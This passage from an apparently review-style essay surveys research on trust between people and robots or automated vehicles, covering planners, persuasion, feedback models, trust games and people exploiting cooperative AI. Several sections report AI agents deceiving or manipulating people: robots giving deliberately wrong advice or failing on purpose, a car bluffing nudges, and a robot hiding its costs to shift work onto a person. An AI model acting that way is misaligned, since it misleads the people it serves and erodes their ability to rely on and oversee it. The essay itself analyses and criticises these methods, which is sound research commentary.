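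If she does the opposite of what the robot recommends when she doesn't trust it, low trust is as useful to the robot as high trust. At a trust of 0.8, the robot can recommend the right action, and she takes it 80% of the time. At 0.2, it can recommend the wrong action, and she still takes the right one 80% of the time. The worst level is 0.5, where its advice has no effect on her chance of taking the right action.

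When her trust starts near 0.5, the planner should therefore move it away from 0.5 in either direction, and lowering it is faster. Guo and colleagues use the two-gain count described earlier, with a gain of 10 for successes and 20 for failures. Starting from totals of 50 good and 50 bad, one piece of good advice raises trust to 0.55, while one piece of bad advice lowers it to 0.42. Once trust is below 0.5, bad advice leads her to the right action more often than not and lowers her trust further, which strengthens the case for giving bad advice next time.

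Under the disuse model, the planner doesn't lower the person's trust, because a person who ignores a well-informed robot makes worse decisions. But Guo and colleagues found that a robot whose information is no better than the person's does better when trust is low. As with the wine glass, lowering trust helps when the person is the better choice for the job.

Their remedy is a "trust-seeking" reward, which adds a bonus whenever the robot's action raises trust. At site $k$ the bonus is

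$$\frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

The bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks to 0.04 at the last site. By comparison, a wrong decision about the gear loses 44 to 49 points. With the bonus, the planner gives honest advice in most situations while several sites remain. At the last site, the bonus is too small to matter, and the planner again gives reversed advice if trust is low.

The table shows the average mission reward over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33. Numbers closer to zero are better.

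| What the person does when she doesn't follow advice | Planner expects the opposite | Same planner with trust bonus | Planner expects her own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | −768 | −833 | −878 |
| Uses her own judgement | −809 | −763 | −711 |

If people really do the opposite, the bonus makes the mission about 8% worse, although trust ends at 0.35 instead of 0.22. If the planner is wrong about them, the bonus improves the result. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus does almost no harm in either case. Guo and colleagues conclude that seeking trust is harmless if trust is already high but can harm the mission if it is low.

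The bigger question is whether people behave like this. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but ran no experiment with participants. Someone who distrusts advice about a possible threat seems more likely to fall back on her own judgement than to do the opposite of what was advised. In that case, the planner that assumes this from the start is best, and it needs no bonus.

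### The least trust that persuasion needs

A person's trust also limits what an agent can achieve by signalling. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) models an automated car and a human driver who reach a junction at the same time. The car intends either to go or to stop, and the driver initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it will go. Driving on regardless gives her 1 point if the car stops and −3 if it goes. Driving only when the way is clear gives her −1 if the car stops, because she waited unnecessarily, and 0 if it goes.

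Let $p$ be the probability she assigns to the car going. Driving on is worth $(1-p) - 3p$ to her, and waiting is worth $-(1-p)$. Waiting is at least as good for her as driving on once $p$ reaches 0.4, so the car has to raise $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4. It tries to do this by nudging forward.

Trust determines how much a nudge changes her mind. Her belief is a weighted average of what she thought before and what Bayes' rule would tell her to think:

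$$p = (1-T) \times 0.2 + T \times p_{\text{Bayes}}$$

A perfectly convincing signal raises $p_{\text{Bayes}}$ to at most 1, which gives $p = 0.2 + 0.8T$ and reaches 0.4 when $T$ is 0.25. Below that level of trust, no signal can persuade her, and the car should use a safe default such as always yielding. The minimum trust is higher if she is less afraid of a collision or more convinced that automated cars always stop.

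Above the minimum, the car has some persuasive power to spare, and Peng and colleagues use it to make her wait more often. They borrow a method from economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a public rule for when it will send a signal. Their car always nudges when it intends to go, and sometimes also when it intends to stop. It does the second as often as it can without making nudges too unreliable to work:

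| Driver's trust | Chance of a nudge when the car will stop | Share of nudges that are bluffs | Encounters in which she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 11% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.60 | 22% | 47% | 38% |
| 1.00 | 38% | 60% | 50% |

The more the driver trusts the car, the more often it can bluff by nudging when it is about to stop. Peng and colleagues call the method transparent because the driver knows the rule. That is true in their model, but on a real road someone would have to tell her that almost half the nudges come from cars that are about to stop. The bluffs also lower her score. At a trust of 0.6, she averages 0.45 points per encounter, compared with 0.80 if the car nudged only when it was about to go. Peng and colleagues count her waiting as a success whether or not she needed to wait.

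Peng and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with eight automated cars and eight simulated drivers whose trust was fixed at 0.6. A car that used the correct trust value nudged forward 1.64 units and had no collisions. A car that assumed complete trust nudged forward only 1.45 units, too little to persuade the driver to stop, and collided in 20% of encounters. These collisions happened because the car drove on without checking whether the driver had stopped, which no real car should do. The simulated drivers followed the same formulas as the theory, so the close match between theory and simulation mostly confirms the algebra. The researchers leave tests with people and trust that changes over time for future work.

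### Maximum, calibrated or sufficient trust

These planners use trust to reach other goals, but a designer could also make trust itself the goal. The simplest such goal is to maximise trust, which suits a robot that never fails but is risky for any other. When Chen and colleagues had their planner maximise trust with the unreliable robot, a broken glass mattered only through its effect on trust. The planner started with the glass, partly because a failure reduces trust less early on, when there is less trust to lose.

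High trust also does not reliably indicate that a team is doing well. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated people ended with an average trust of 73 out of 100 in robots that were 40% reliable, and 38 in robots that were 90% reliable. Teams with the unreliable robots succeeded at 33% of their tasks, and teams with the reliable robots at 64%. However, trust started at 70 in the unreliable robots and only 20 in the reliable ones. Over about 33 simulated hours, trust in the reliable robots rose by 18 points. Trust in the unreliable robots should have fallen but rose by 3. The model matched earlier research on only four of eight influences on trust, so this rise may be a fault in the model rather than evidence of how people behave.

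Aiming for calibrated trust, which accurately reflects the robot's ability, avoids the problem. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*. They want robots to achieve calibrated trust by understanding people's actions and communicating their own intentions clearly. If a robot succeeds with the glass 70% of the time, a person with calibrated trust takes over, whereas a person with maximum trust lets the robot handle it and the team loses 0.6 points on average.

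But people rarely need an exact estimate of the robot's success rate. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, an estimate of 76% leads to the same decision. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) argues for "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. The amount of trust needed changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building requires less trust than a drone flying near civilians.

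Webb and Hunt's most useful idea is that a robot can hand more control to a person who doesn't trust it enough for a task, instead of trying to raise her trust. This lowers the amount of trust the task requires. It also avoids a weakness of sufficient trust as a goal, which is that it can require the person to overestimate the robot. For example, the robot might have a 70% chance of moving the glass safely when she would leave it alone only if she believed the chance was above 75%. Handing over the glass solves the problem without changing her mind. Webb and Hunt haven't tested their framework as a whole, though.

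*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes sufficient trust a formal requirement. An automated car has to visit three places in order. The passenger's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, must never fall below 2, and must have at least a 50% chance of being 6 or higher at the end. The car influences trust by choosing its route, since roads differ in the incidents it has to handle, such as a pedestrian or an oncoming truck.

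In a driving simulator with 21 people, trust-aware routes met the requirement 85% of the time and the shortest routes 77.5% of the time. The difference, about three drives in 40, could easily be chance. Average trust was 4.6 on the trust-aware routes and 4.4 on the shortest. The method can also take passengers on a detour to improve their opinion of the car. Several participants suggested a more direct way to gain their trust, which was for the car to brake noticeably earlier for pedestrians.

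### Should an agent manage someone's trust?

The best argument for managing trust is that an agent affects it anyway. A robot has to choose which object to pick up first, and if it ignores trust, it may choose the one that makes people stop it. Misplaced trust can also do harm. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed patients with the help of a simulated AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

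The argument against planning around trust is that a planner that can influence trust will use that influence for whatever goal it has. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show this with a robot and a person who carry plates to a table. Each gets a point for every plate that ends up there but loses points for carrying. The robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries in a turn, and the person loses 0.25 times the square. They have two turns, and only one of them can carry plates in each turn, up to two at a time.

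If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot brings two plates each turn. It gets 2.4 points and she gets 4. If she doesn't know them and takes its behaviour at face value, it brings only one plate in the first turn. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself in the second. The robot now gets 2.8 points and she gets 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. The robot deceives her because it maximises its own reward using an accurate model of a trusting person, not because anyone programmed it to deceive. Losey and Sadigh think such influence could also be used for good, to keep people involved when they rely too much on an assistive robot.

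Chen and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving the robot and the person the same rewards. The robot then lowers the person's trust only when that helps the team, at least if its model of the person is right. But Chen and colleagues also assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, and discovering that it had failed deliberately would undermine that assumption. People would then have to wonder whether each failure was real, so real failures would become less useful as warnings. The damage might be hard to repair. Webb and Hunt quote a participant from an earlier experiment in which the robots stopped responding for a while: "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Influence and trust can also conflict in traffic, and the controller in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) explicitly trades one against the other.

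A reasonable test is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. Starting with the bottles passes this test, because the robot could announce that it is beginning with the easy objects to show her how it does, and she would learn just as much. Dropping bottles on purpose fails, and so does giving bad advice in the hope that she'll do the opposite. Peng and colleagues' nudges pass in theory, since the theory assumes that the person knows the rule.

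Srinivasan and Thomason's own method also passes. Their assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. The method worked for doctors and for laypeople answering science questions, and with a real language model in place of the simulated assistant.

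However, Srinivasan and Thomason's users reported their trust after every problem. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the interaction alone, none of their methods could identify moments of high and low trust accurately enough. A wrong estimate that leads to an unnecessary explanation wastes a few seconds, but one that leads a planner to drop bottles could reduce the trust of someone who already trusted the robot too little.

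## What happens when both sides adapt

When a car and a driver both adjust to each other, each side's trust affects the evidence the other sees. A car that trusts the driver yields more often. If she responds by yielding more herself, the car's trust in her rises further. Distrust can grow in the same way. Whether trust or distrust grows this way depends on how sharply each side's behaviour changes with its trust.

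### Two scores that feed on each other

Suppose A and B meet repeatedly. A keeps a trust score $T_A$ for B, and B keeps a score $T_B$ for A. Each cooperates with a probability that is an S-shaped function of its own score:

$$\sigma(T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(T-0.5)}}$$

The steepness $k$ sets how sharply behaviour changes around a trust of 0.5. At $k = 10$, an agent cooperates 27% of the time when its trust is 0.4 and 73% of the time when it is 0.6. At $k = 3$, the figures are 43% and 57%.

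Both sides update with a running average. Since B's acts move A's score, the scores change on average by

$$T_A' = (1-\alpha)\,T_A + \alpha\,\sigma(T_B), \qquad T_B' = (1-\alpha)\,T_B + \alpha\,\sigma(T_A)$$

The scores stop changing when $T_A = \sigma(T_B)$ and $T_B = \sigma(T_A)$. The two scores must then be equal, because if A's score were higher, A would cooperate more than B, which would make B's score higher. So the resting points are the solutions of $T = \sigma(T)$.

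With a steepness of $k = 10$ there are three equilibria, at about 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. With $k = 3$ there is only one, at 0.5. The difference comes from the slope of the curve at 0.5, which is $k/4$ and so exceeds 1 when $k$ is above 4. If both scores drift from 0.50 to 0.51, each side's chance of cooperating rises by 0.025 at $k = 10$. That is more than the scores rose, so they keep climbing. At $k = 3$ the chance rises by only 0.0075, so the scores fall back.

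Here are the average scores for two partners with an update rate of 0.1:

| Steepness | Both start at | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Steep pairs end up in near-total cooperation or near-total hostility, depending on where they started. The outcome for shallow pairs doesn't depend on their starting point, but they never cooperate more than half the time. Even an agent with complete trust would defect 18% of the time at $k = 3$, and those defections lower its partner's score.

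When the partners start with different scores, a steep pair moves toward mutual trust if the scores add up to more than 1 and toward mutual distrust if they add up to less. A partner who starts at 0.8 can bring one who starts at 0.3 to trust, but a partner who starts at 0.6 can't. This is an argument for having a car start with more trust in drivers it doesn't know. If the car starts at 0.5, the driver has to start above 0.5 for the pair to move toward trust, but if the car starts at 0.7, she only has to start above 0.3.

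The system has two stable states whenever the product of the two sides' steepness values is above 16, even if the values differ. For example, a car with a steepness of 10 and a driver with a steepness of 2 can get stuck in one of these states. A cooperation threshold is the extreme case of a steep curve, because behaviour flips completely at a single value.

### Noise and forgiveness

These equations describe averages, but each real act is all or nothing. Near the unstable point at 0.5, a couple of lucky or unlucky acts can decide which way a pair goes.

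Once a steep pair has settled into trust, the update rate determines how well that trust survives mistakes. Suppose both scores are 0.99 and A blocks B once by mistake. With an update rate of 0.6, as in the highway merging simulation of Pan and colleagues, B's score drops to 0.40 and B has a 74% chance of retaliating in the next round. With a rate of 0.1, B's score drops only to 0.89 and the chance of retaliation is 2%. At this slower rate, A would have to act badly about a dozen times in a row before the pair became more likely to fall into distrust than to recover.

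But the same inertia keeps a hostile pair hostile. Because the curve is symmetric, one side would have to cooperate about a dozen times in a row, mostly without return, before the two trusted each other. Few drivers would do that for a car, and a merge is too short for that many exchanges.

Constant background noise moves the two stable states closer together. At $k = 10$, they move to 0.88 and 0.12 if 10% of acts come out as the opposite of what the agent intended, and they merge into one when the error rate reaches 30%.

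Shifting the curve to the left models forgiveness, because agents then cooperate at lower levels of trust. If both sides' curves are centred on 0.4 instead of 0.5, the unstable point moves down to 0.33, and more pairs end up trusting each other. If both are centred below about 0.32, the distrustful state disappears, and every pair eventually recovers.

This makes the agents easier to exploit for people who cooperate occasionally, but not for those who never do. An agent with a centre of 0.3 cooperates half the time with a partner who cooperates 30% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent centred on 0.5. With a partner whose score is zero, the agent centred on 0.3 still cooperates only 5% of the time.

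### A driver leading driverless trucks

Truck platooning is one of the few applications for which researchers have modeled trust in both directions. A human drives the first truck, and automated trucks follow closely to save fuel. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, link the two directions of trust through the distance between trucks. They specify that the follower's "trust" in the driver is only a reliability score computed from her driving.

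The loop has four steps:

- The follower keeps a gap of one second when it fully trusts the driver, rising to 1.5 seconds when it doesn't trust her at all.
- The driver compares the gap with the one she expects, which is 1.1 seconds on average. Her rating of the follower falls with the square of the relative difference.
- Her trust in the follower moves 20% of the way towards that rating at each time step.
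- Her driving quality rises in a straight line from 0.5 at no trust to 1 at full trust, and the follower's score for her moves 20% of the way towards it.

In the first of two simulations, both scores start at 0.8 and climb to nearly 1. In the second they start at 0.6, and the driver makes an error that cuts her driving quality to 0.3 for half a second. The follower's score for her drops to about 0.3, the gap grows from 28 to about 37 metres, and her trust in the follower falls moderately. Then both scores recover.

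Li and colleagues describe this as a negative loop that amplifies the initial error, but a lasting downward spiral is impossible with their settings. If the follower's trust in the driver fell to zero, the gap would be 1.5 seconds, and a driver who expected 1.1 seconds would still rate the follower at 0.74. If her trust settled there, her driving quality would be 0.87, which would raise the follower's trust again. After one pass around the loop, a change in the follower's trust shrinks to about a third of its original size or less, whereas a spiral would require it to grow. The model's only steady state is one of high mutual trust. Li and colleagues leave low-trust steady states to future work, and finding one would take different settings.

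No driver took part, so the paper describes and simulates these loops but doesn't measure them. The simulated loop is also far too fast. For the gap to grow by nine metres in half a second, the follower would have to travel about 65 km/h slower than the leader, so the model apparently sets the gap directly and leaves out the truck's motion. The last step, that a trusting driver drives better, is the most doubtful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may become less vigilant when they relax. The follower's good behaviour would eventually lower its score for those drivers.

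The most practical suggestion is for the following truck to explain its behavior. If a dashboard message tells the driver that the truck has dropped back because her driving looked uncertain, she may not take the wide gap as a sign that the truck is incompetent. The gap would then affect her trust less, without the truck becoming less cautious.

### When learners come to trust

In the S-curve model, the modeller chooses how trust affects behaviour, whereas learning agents have to discover whether trusting benefits them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Decoding trust* with a simplified trust game in which the trustor either keeps 1 unit or invests it. An investment triples, and the trustee then either returns half, so that each gets 1.5, or keeps all 3, so that the trustor gets nothing.

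Both players use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. Here the situation is what both players did in the previous round. The players take turns in the two roles, and each player keeps a separate table for each role. Neither has an explicit trust score.

At first, both sides learn the behavior predicted for selfish players. Trustees find that keeping the money pays better, trustors find that investing loses money, and investment declines for around a hundred rounds. Betrayal then stops paying because there is no investment left to keep. Trustees drift towards returning money, trustors respond by investing, and each change makes the other more profitable. In the end, the trustor invests after a round in which the trustee chose to reciprocate and withholds after a betrayal. The players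 learn this strategy, which is close to tit for tat, without being programmed with it.

Trust emerged only when the players learned slowly and gave enough weight to future rewards, as with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. It failed to emerge when the learning rate was 0.9, because each new experience overwrote what they had learned from earlier ones, and when the discount factor was 0.1, because expected later investments were worth too little. Trust also fell steadily as random exploration increased. These results are consistent with the S-curve model, in which fast updating and noise also harm cooperation, although the learning rate here applies to the value of actions and not to a trust score.

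Trust also depends on the payoffs. The trustor has to at least get its money back, so when investments triple, the trustee must return at least a third. Trust broke down when the trustee had to return more than about 80%, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a desire for a fair division. It was strongest when the trustee could keep at least half.

The threshold of one half may come from the length of the punishment rather than from fairness. The learned punishment lasts only one round, so a trustee can betray in one round, show willingness in the next, when there is no money to return, and then receive another investment. This earns the trustee the whole pot every second round, an average of half a pot per round. A patient trustee therefore gains from steady honesty only if honesty lets it keep at least half of each pot.

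When a learner's partner doesn't adapt, by contrast, there is a single right answer, and the learner can find it from any starting point with enough practice. In *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023), a learning trustor played against trustees with fixed habits. If the amount sent is multiplied by $K$, and the trustee returns a share $s$ of it with probability $q$, each unit sent brings back $sqK$ on average. The trustor should send everything if $sqK$ is above 1 and nothing if it is below. With $K = 3$, a trustee who returns half the money half the time gives 0.75, and the simulated trustors learned to send nothing. One who returns all of it half the time gives 1.5, and they learned to send everything. If the trustee were also learning, the right amount to send would depend on what the trustee had learned so far, and the trustee's best response would likewise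 depend on the trustor.

The Q-learners' behaviour took around a million rounds to settle completely. No driver has that many encounters with automated cars, so the simulations are better evidence about what can sustain trust than about how people acquire it. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that the field's principles still lack direct tests in behavioural experiments, and that other learning rules might produce the same patterns. They cite one encouraging experiment, in which experienced players trusted each other much less in repeated games with a known end than in open-ended ones.

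### Trust as checking less

In all of these models, an agent that trusts more also cooperates more. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that this confuses trust with one of its results. They define trust as reduced monitoring, so the less you check what a partner does, the more you trust it.

Under this definition, trust and cooperation don't always occur together. A manager who cooperates with a supplier but inspects every delivery doesn't trust the supplier. Someone can also defect every time without ever checking. The definition makes trust observable in both people and machines, since an experimenter only has to count how often they check. Perret and colleagues cite a study in which participants in a repeated trust game could pay for information about their partner. They bought less of it when it cost more, and less in later rounds.

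Perret and colleagues tested the idea with a strategy that starts as tit for tat and checks its partner's move in every round, which reduces its payoff. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates without checking in 75% of rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit for tat permanently. They put this strategy in a simulated population with four other strategies, where agents tended to copy whoever was doing better.

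When checking reduced a player's payoff by a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation, the trusting strategy became common in all three types of game studied. It raised cooperation most in games with a strong temptation to defect, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In stag hunts it made little difference as long as nobody made mistakes, because unconditional cooperators did just as well without checking.

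When players made mistakes, checking only some of the time helped in every type of game, because an agent can't retaliate for an accident it didn't notice. Suppose a partner defects by accident in 2% of rounds. Tit for tat reacts to every accident, or about once in 50 rounds, while an agent that checks a quarter of the time sees one only about once in 200. Checking less often is therefore a kind of forgiveness, and it also saves money.

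Checking less often also creates an opening for a partner that behaves well until checks become rare and then defects. If the agent checks 25% of rounds, such a partner can defect for about four rounds on average, including the one in which it is caught. If the agent checks only 4%, the average rises to 25 rounds. Perret and colleagues included this strategy in their population, and trust survived. Checking only 4% of the time reduced the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma but increased cooperation in the two milder games. Their agents also can't regain trust once they lose it, so the model is of little use for studying how relationships are repaired.

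Defining trust as reduced monitoring works better when monitoring takes effort. The definition suits a person, such as a platoon leader who has stopped looking in the mirror. It suits an automated car less well, because the car's sensors run all the time and it saves almost nothing by ignoring the driver behind it. For the car, a score that predicts the driver's behaviour is more useful.

Checking can also become so burdensome that trust turns into neglect. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the same definition of trust to people who use AI systems and the developers who build them. Developers choose between safe and unsafe systems. Users can always adopt, never adopt, check every time, or check less once they have seen enough good or bad behaviour. A user gains 4 points from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. A developer gains 4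 points from each adoption, loses 0.5 if it makes the system safe, and loses only 0.1 as a penalty if it doesn't.

With a penalty this low, only users' checks give developers a reason to be safe. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 points per round from a user who never checks, while a safe one earns 3.5. A user who checks drops an unsafe system after the first of ten rounds, so its developer averages only 0.39 points per round from that user. Developers therefore do better by being safe as long as at least 11% of adopting users check. But once developers are safe, each user would rather leave the checking to someone else.

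In the evolutionary version of the model, behaviour cycles when each check deducts 0.5 points. Developers behave well, users stop checking, developers exploit that, and users start checking again. When each check deducts 1 point, the system ends with unsafe developers and hardly any users. Widespread trust makes cheating profitable in this model, so trust and good behaviour don't reinforce each other as they do in the S-curve model.

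Q-learning agents kept cooperating at higher checking costs, with developers mostly staying safe at 1 point per check and turning unsafe at 2. Slow learning and more exploration made cooperation more robust. With ten times as much exploration, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2 points, because random choices kept some users checking. In Zheng and colleagues' two-player game, exploration hurt trust, so its effect evidently depends on whether it mainly causes accidents or keeps useful behaviour from dying out. Bashir and colleagues conclude that checking should have a low cost and that penalties should exceed the cost of safety. However, each of their developers is either safe or unsafe throughout a relationship, so the model leaves out developers who build up trust before exploiting it.

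### Drivers who learn that a car will yield

People don't always return good treatment. A driver may refuse to let an automated car in because they are confident it will behave safely. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* has the best direct evidence of this, from a study in which 30 people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. An automated car started ahead of them and tried to merge into their lane. Each participant did 20 merges in a row with each of three controllers, in an order that varied between participants.

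All three controllers estimated what the driver believed about the car, on a scale from "it will assert itself" to "it will yield". They differed in what they did about it:

- The transparent controller chose movements that left the driver in little doubt, with a slight preference for signalling that it would accommodate her.
- The unpredictable controller chose movements that kept her guessing, with a slight preference for looking assertive.
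- The switching controller was transparent by default. It became unpredictable if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or if the driver seemed too sure that it would yield, and it switched back once neither was true.

The researchers measured how far the human driver advanced along the lane during each merge, since a driver who yields advances less. Participants then rated each controller from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether they had trusted the vehicle to behave safely.

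| Controller | Median trust | Median comfort | How far drivers advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 | Farthest, and increasing over the 20 merges |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | Significantly less than with the transparent controller |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | About the same as with the switching controller |

People exploited the controller they trusted most, and did so more as they got to know it. The switching controller got drivers to yield about as well as the unpredictable one, although failing to find a difference among 30 people doesn't show that the two are equally effective. The switching controller also earned a little more trust. That difference was statistically significant, but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. People also found it harder to anticipate than the transparent controller, with medians of 4 and 6 respectively.

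Exploitation reverses one of the curves in the feedback equations. The driver's score is her expectation that the car will yield, and her chance of cooperating falls as that score rises. With a steepness of 10 and an update rate of 0.1, the state of mutual trust disappears. Both scores move toward 0.5 wherever they start, and each side yields about half the time. Starting with more trust or forgiving more can't secure lasting cooperation from such a driver.

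The transparent controller was both predictable and yielding, so either trait could explain why drivers took advantage of it. The study didn't test people with a controller that was predictable but firm, always signalling early that it would merge and then doing so whenever it was safe. The researchers tried such a controller only in simulation, where drivers advanced 1,963 units against it, almost the same as against the yielding one (1,958) and far more than against the unpredictable one (1,534). They concluded that predictability matters and the direction of the driver's belief doesn't.

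But the simulated drivers were programmed to become aggressive whenever the car stayed predictable for a while and cautious when its behavior was uncertain, so the simulation could hardly have come out differently. A real driver who is sure that a car is about to pull in front of her has a good reason to brake. Until someone tests a firm and predictable car with people, the study doesn't show that the car has to keep drivers uncertain.

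The researchers also ran the switching controller on a real vehicle, which merged ahead of a human-driven one in ten repeated encounters. The driver consistently yielded. The test shows that the controller runs fast enough for a real car, but the researchers didn't test another controller for comparison.

The switching rule is a simple form of changing trust. The car accommodates the driver until her recent record gets too bad, withdraws for a while, and then gives her another chance. Because it judges five merges together, it is also less sensitive to a single accident than Pan and colleagues' car, for which one bad act was enough. The car's response to lost trust may be the weaker part of the design, since punishing the driver with unpredictable driving is uncomfortable for everyone nearby. Clearly refusing to yield might teach her the same lesson.

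### Exploitation without any learning

BAIT's drivers needed some merges to learn what they could get away with, but in other experiments people exploited machines in a single encounter. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them. They did so only when it benefited them, and they felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI. The study included nine experiments with five games, according to an abstract published by the NOMIS Foundation.

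The clearest case is a trust game with fixed payoffs. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the choice to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among American participants in the second role, 75% chose the fair split when the first player was human and 34% when it was an AI. They knew that their partner had cooperated, so a lack of trust can't explain the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose at the same time, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI.

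The effect may not be universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. In the second role of the trust game, 66% chose the fair split with a human and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. Neither difference was statistically significant. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

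This is good evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan, but not that it is absent. The Japanese gap of ten percentage points in the trust game is in the same direction as the American one, and a study with groups of this size could easily miss a modest effect. The study reused the American data from 2021 and collected new data only in Japan, so it does not retest the American result. The difference between the two countries was clear in the trust game but not statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma.

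Participants in these experiments played one round for small sums against an AI they knew only from a short description. Nobody would get hurt, and nobody would remember what they did. In traffic, however, blocking a car can cause a crash, and commuters may meet the same fleet every morning. The risk of collision should make people more careful, while repeated meetings could reduce or increase exploitation, depending on how the cars respond.

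Ophelia Deroy, senior author on the 2021 study, expects people to take advantage of a robot once they realise that it will cooperate "no matter what". In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, she warns that automated cars could end up in traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them in. A trust score removes that certainty by making a car's cooperation conditional. But a driver has a selfish reason to care about her score only if she expects to meet that car again, or another car that shares its records. If cars instead kept one score for all human drivers, almost all the consequences of a driver's bad behaviour would fall on other drivers, including considerate ones.

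## Simulation tests against fixed and trust-free agents

An agent that cooperates conditionally has to keep track of its partners, and it will sometimes punish one of them for an accident. Simulation is the easiest place to check whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Researchers can rerun the same traffic with the trust score switched off, though few have done so.

### What a fair test needs

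Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of many partners, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some partners play tit for tat, and the rest always defect. The table shows the average total payoff per partner for two agents that never change and for one that plays tit for tat, which is about the simplest form of changing trust.

| Partners who play tit for tat | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects | Agent plays tit for tat |
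|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 15 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 27 | 13.6 | 27.9 |
| 100% | 30 | 14 | 30 |

When 90% of partners reciprocate, the agent whose trust changes earns about twice as much as the agent that always defects, but only 3% more than the one that always cooperates. A researcher who compared it only with the agent that always defects would credit changing trust with a gain that comes almost entirely from cooperating. When all partners are alike, the agent whose trust changes earns no more than the best fixed agent and can earn slightly less. Changing trust helps most in a mixed population, and when 50% of partners reciprocate, it earns the agent 30% more than the best fixed agent.

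To isolate the effect of changing trust, researchers need three versions of the same learner: one without a trust variable, one with the best of several fixed cooperation weights (λ), and one whose λ changes with trust. All three should meet the same varied partners and have the same information about them, or the changing version could do better just because it has a better memory. The comparison should also use real outcomes such as collisions and travel time, because an agent with a changing λ can collect more reward without driving any better.

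### Trust-MARL on a simulated highway

Pan and colleagues tested Trust-MARL in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on the ten-kilometre highway described earlier. They varied demand (300, 600 and 900 vehicles an hour, a fifth of them from the ramp) and the share of automated cars (0%, 30%, 70% and 100%). Each combination ran for an hour of warm-up and five hours of recording, with ten random seeds. The simulated human drivers were the rule-based ones with fixed politeness.

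Pan and colleagues compared Trust-MARL with three other controllers. The first follows fixed merging rules. In the second, each car learns for itself without explicit cooperation. The third, which they credit to *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), uses trust and game theory but doesn't learn. The figures below for collisions, travel time and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) are for 900 vehicles an hour with every car automated.

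| Controller | Collision rate | Travel time | Jerk | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5.2% | 780 s | 1.5 m/s³ | over 1,000 s |
| Learning without cooperation | 4% | in between | in between | 820 s |
| Trust without learning | about 3.2% | in between | in between | 610 s |
| Trust-MARL | 2.5% | 700 s | 0.8 m/s³ | 410 s |

When every car is automated, Trust-MARL roughly halves collisions and jerk compared with fixed rules and shortens trips by 10%. Changing trust should add the least in this condition, because all the cars run the same controller and there are no human drivers, even simulated ones. Learning without cooperation already lowers collisions to 4%. The rest of the improvement could come from cooperation itself, the game-theoretic module or trust, and these figures can't separate their effects.

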